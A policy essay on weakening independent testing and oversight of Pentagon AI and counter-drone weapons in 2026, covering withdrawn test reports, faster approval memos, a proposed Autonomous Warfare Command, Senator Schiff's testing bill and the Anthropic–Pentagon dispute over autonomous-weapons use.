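On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, which requires an FBI background check. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said it restricted access because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

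This is a real danger, since modern AI is very good at that kind of work. But it is a better reason to withhold future details than to withdraw old reports, which any interested government has had years to download. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the withdrawn reports online. Its policy director argues that the law plainly requires the office to publish its unclassified reports. Officials also briefly removed the reports after the September 2001 attacks, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

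*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports critics' view that the withdrawal was part of a wider effort to reduce oversight. Whatever the motive, the withdrawal will make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the cuts did any damage. If the next few annual reports had been public and had described fewer faults, readers could have asked whether the weapons had improved or the office had stopped finding problems.

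Outsiders most need to know the number of trials, the number of wrongful engagements and whether any trial included civilians. A government could publish these facts without revealing much about how to defeat a weapon.

### Three posts out of ten

The Pentagon also has an office that it assigned in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. A GAO audit found that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the finding in October, and the office may have hired more people since February.

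This office's staff are among the few people whose job is to ask how an AI system affects anyone other than its users, though the office can't replace the test office. GAO surveyed ten military AI projects and found gaps in monitoring, which suggests that the staff have plenty of work to do.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons applies the argument about speed to approvals. It provides for shared test results, interim approvals and ten-day legal reviews. The current version, a corrected copy dated 5 November, changes which lawyer passes on completed legal reviews. Vincent reported that it also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel.

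The memo treats delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, and a request unanswered for 30 days must go to the secretary's front office. A task force spokesman said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

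The harm done by delaying a weapon to test it depends on the base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones kill one soldier every 50 days at a base in a war zone, and that a new automatic gun would stop them. Two soldiers would then die during a 100-day test programme. If skipping the tests brings a 5% chance that the gun will shoot down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 lives, so the commander is right not to wait. At a base beside an American airport, where drones have killed nobody, the delay does almost no harm. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an airliner with 150 people aboard means an expected loss of 0.15 lives, so the commander should wait.

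ExecutiveGov's summary suggests that commanders should weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. But officials have to explain a refusal in writing, while they can leave the longer-term documentation for an approval until later, so those who are unsure will tend to approve.

Judged as a form of staged fielding, the memo has some of the right parts:

| What staging needs | What the memo provides | What is missing |
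|---|---|---|
| Evidence before each step | Testing must indicate low or manageable risk | A figure for "manageable" |
| Evidence from similar conditions | Reuse of results for the same threat or use case | A rule on how similar the surroundings must be |
| A limited first approval | Interim, conditional or time-limited approvals | A test result that would justify full approval |
| A way to withdraw approval | Approvals can expire; a material change that creates new risk can reopen a safety review | A response to repeated failures when nothing has changed |
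| An independent decision | Existing approval authorities decide | Equal scrutiny of approvals and refusals |

The missing figure matters. If the automatic gun completes 30 test engagements without a wrongful one, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still almost 1 in 10, and two officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is manageable.

Some of these gaps are fairly easy to fill. In March 2026 the task force adopted a standard for repeatable counter-drone tests, which should make results from different bases easier to compare. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the guidelines were not available for public release. The task force will also keep a shared collection of technical data and hazard assessments. If units added every wrongful engagement and near miss, it could work like the pooled reports that Kwik wants commanders to have.

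The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. The department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also rules out compromises to public safety. Still, supervised weapons that defend bases are often exempt from the senior review required by the Pentagon's directive, so the approvals the memo speeds up are a large part of the remaining checks.

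In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how far the services had implemented the task force's guidance for testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June the office changed the objective and retitled the project *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Department of Defense, 2026). Knowing whether the systems work together is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested them properly.

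### A command that tests its own weapons

The Pentagon plans to bring its drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

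The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in Section 917 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The command would have its own budget line and operational test authority, National Law Review reports. The House's bill did not include the provision. In early December, support for the Pentagon's command in the defence bill looked tenuous, according to a news summary accompanying Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

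There are good reasons to let such a command test drones. Its operators would know how drones fail in the field, and it could change a test within days when an enemy changed tactics. Ukraine's developers have improved hit rates by working closely with the troops. But the commander would also be under pressure to field the drones quickly.

Each armed service already tests weapons that it wants to buy, so this conflict of interest isn't new. An independent office is supposed to counter it. The proposal would be less worrying if that office still had 126 authorised posts and could send someone to watch the trials. With 45, it might have to rely on what the command chose to report. One remedy would be to let the command run the trials but give an outside team the independent test dataset and the final say on which scenarios to include.

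### Senate bill 4697

In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require developmental and operational testing of AI-enabled autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The requirement would apply whether or not a weapon is on the test office's list and however the Pentagon buys it, including through the middle tier.

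The tests would have to include "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". Neither the Pentagon's directive nor its test manual requires this so plainly. Testers of the loitering drone could not rely on trials over an empty desert, but they would still have to decide how many civilians and what behaviour count as realistic.

The bill would put much of the directive's structure into law, including senior reviews before development and before fielding, and new reviews after material changes. It also narrows the exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, which would need a senior review if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. The automatic gun beside the airport would probably need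 that certification.

Another clause concerns jamming. A weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its radio link could not select and engage targets, or classes of targets, "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It is unclear how this would apply to the drone, and lawmakers would need to settle it. An operator who has ordered the drone to attack armoured vehicles has arguably already selected a class of target, so the drone could continue its attack without a link. But if the clause requires the operator to have chosen the particular vehicle, the drone would have to stop.

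Schiff's bill would also have the test office keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, which would help identify faults that look like isolated accidents to each unit. However, the office would also have to set standards and approve test plans, and it has little more than a third of its former posts.

The Pentagon could object that the bill is too rigid. After a review of weapons already in service, the secretary would have to stop using any that he could not certify as compliant, even if troops depended on them. The bill exempts some time-critical defences from many of its requirements, but only where death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. A gradual deadline would be safer for weapons with a long record in service. The bill also requires results to be "sufficiently accurate" but gives no figure for accuracy and no method for scoring proportionality.

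The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again. Its prospects may be better then, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The president could still veto the bill.

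### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

Under all these proposals, a public official decides whether a weapon is ready. A dispute in 2026 raised the question of whether the AI supplier should also have a say. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but in February the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best models of the time were not reliable enough. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

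Anthropic and the Pentagon each had part of a good argument. Anthropic knew more than any customer about how its models fail, but it did not know the missions, and elected governments have good reason not to let a supplier decide which weapons an army may have. Amodei's judgement also concerned the models of early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. The Pentagon knew the missions, but a use can be lawful even if the model is not reliable enough for it, and the Pentagon's own test manual excludes generative AI.

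An independent test office would be well placed to settle such a disagreement. It could build scenarios around the company's list of known failures and report how often the model made a wrongful engagement. If a supplier loses government business after expressing doubts, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, and testers would then lose some of the best information about where to look for faults.
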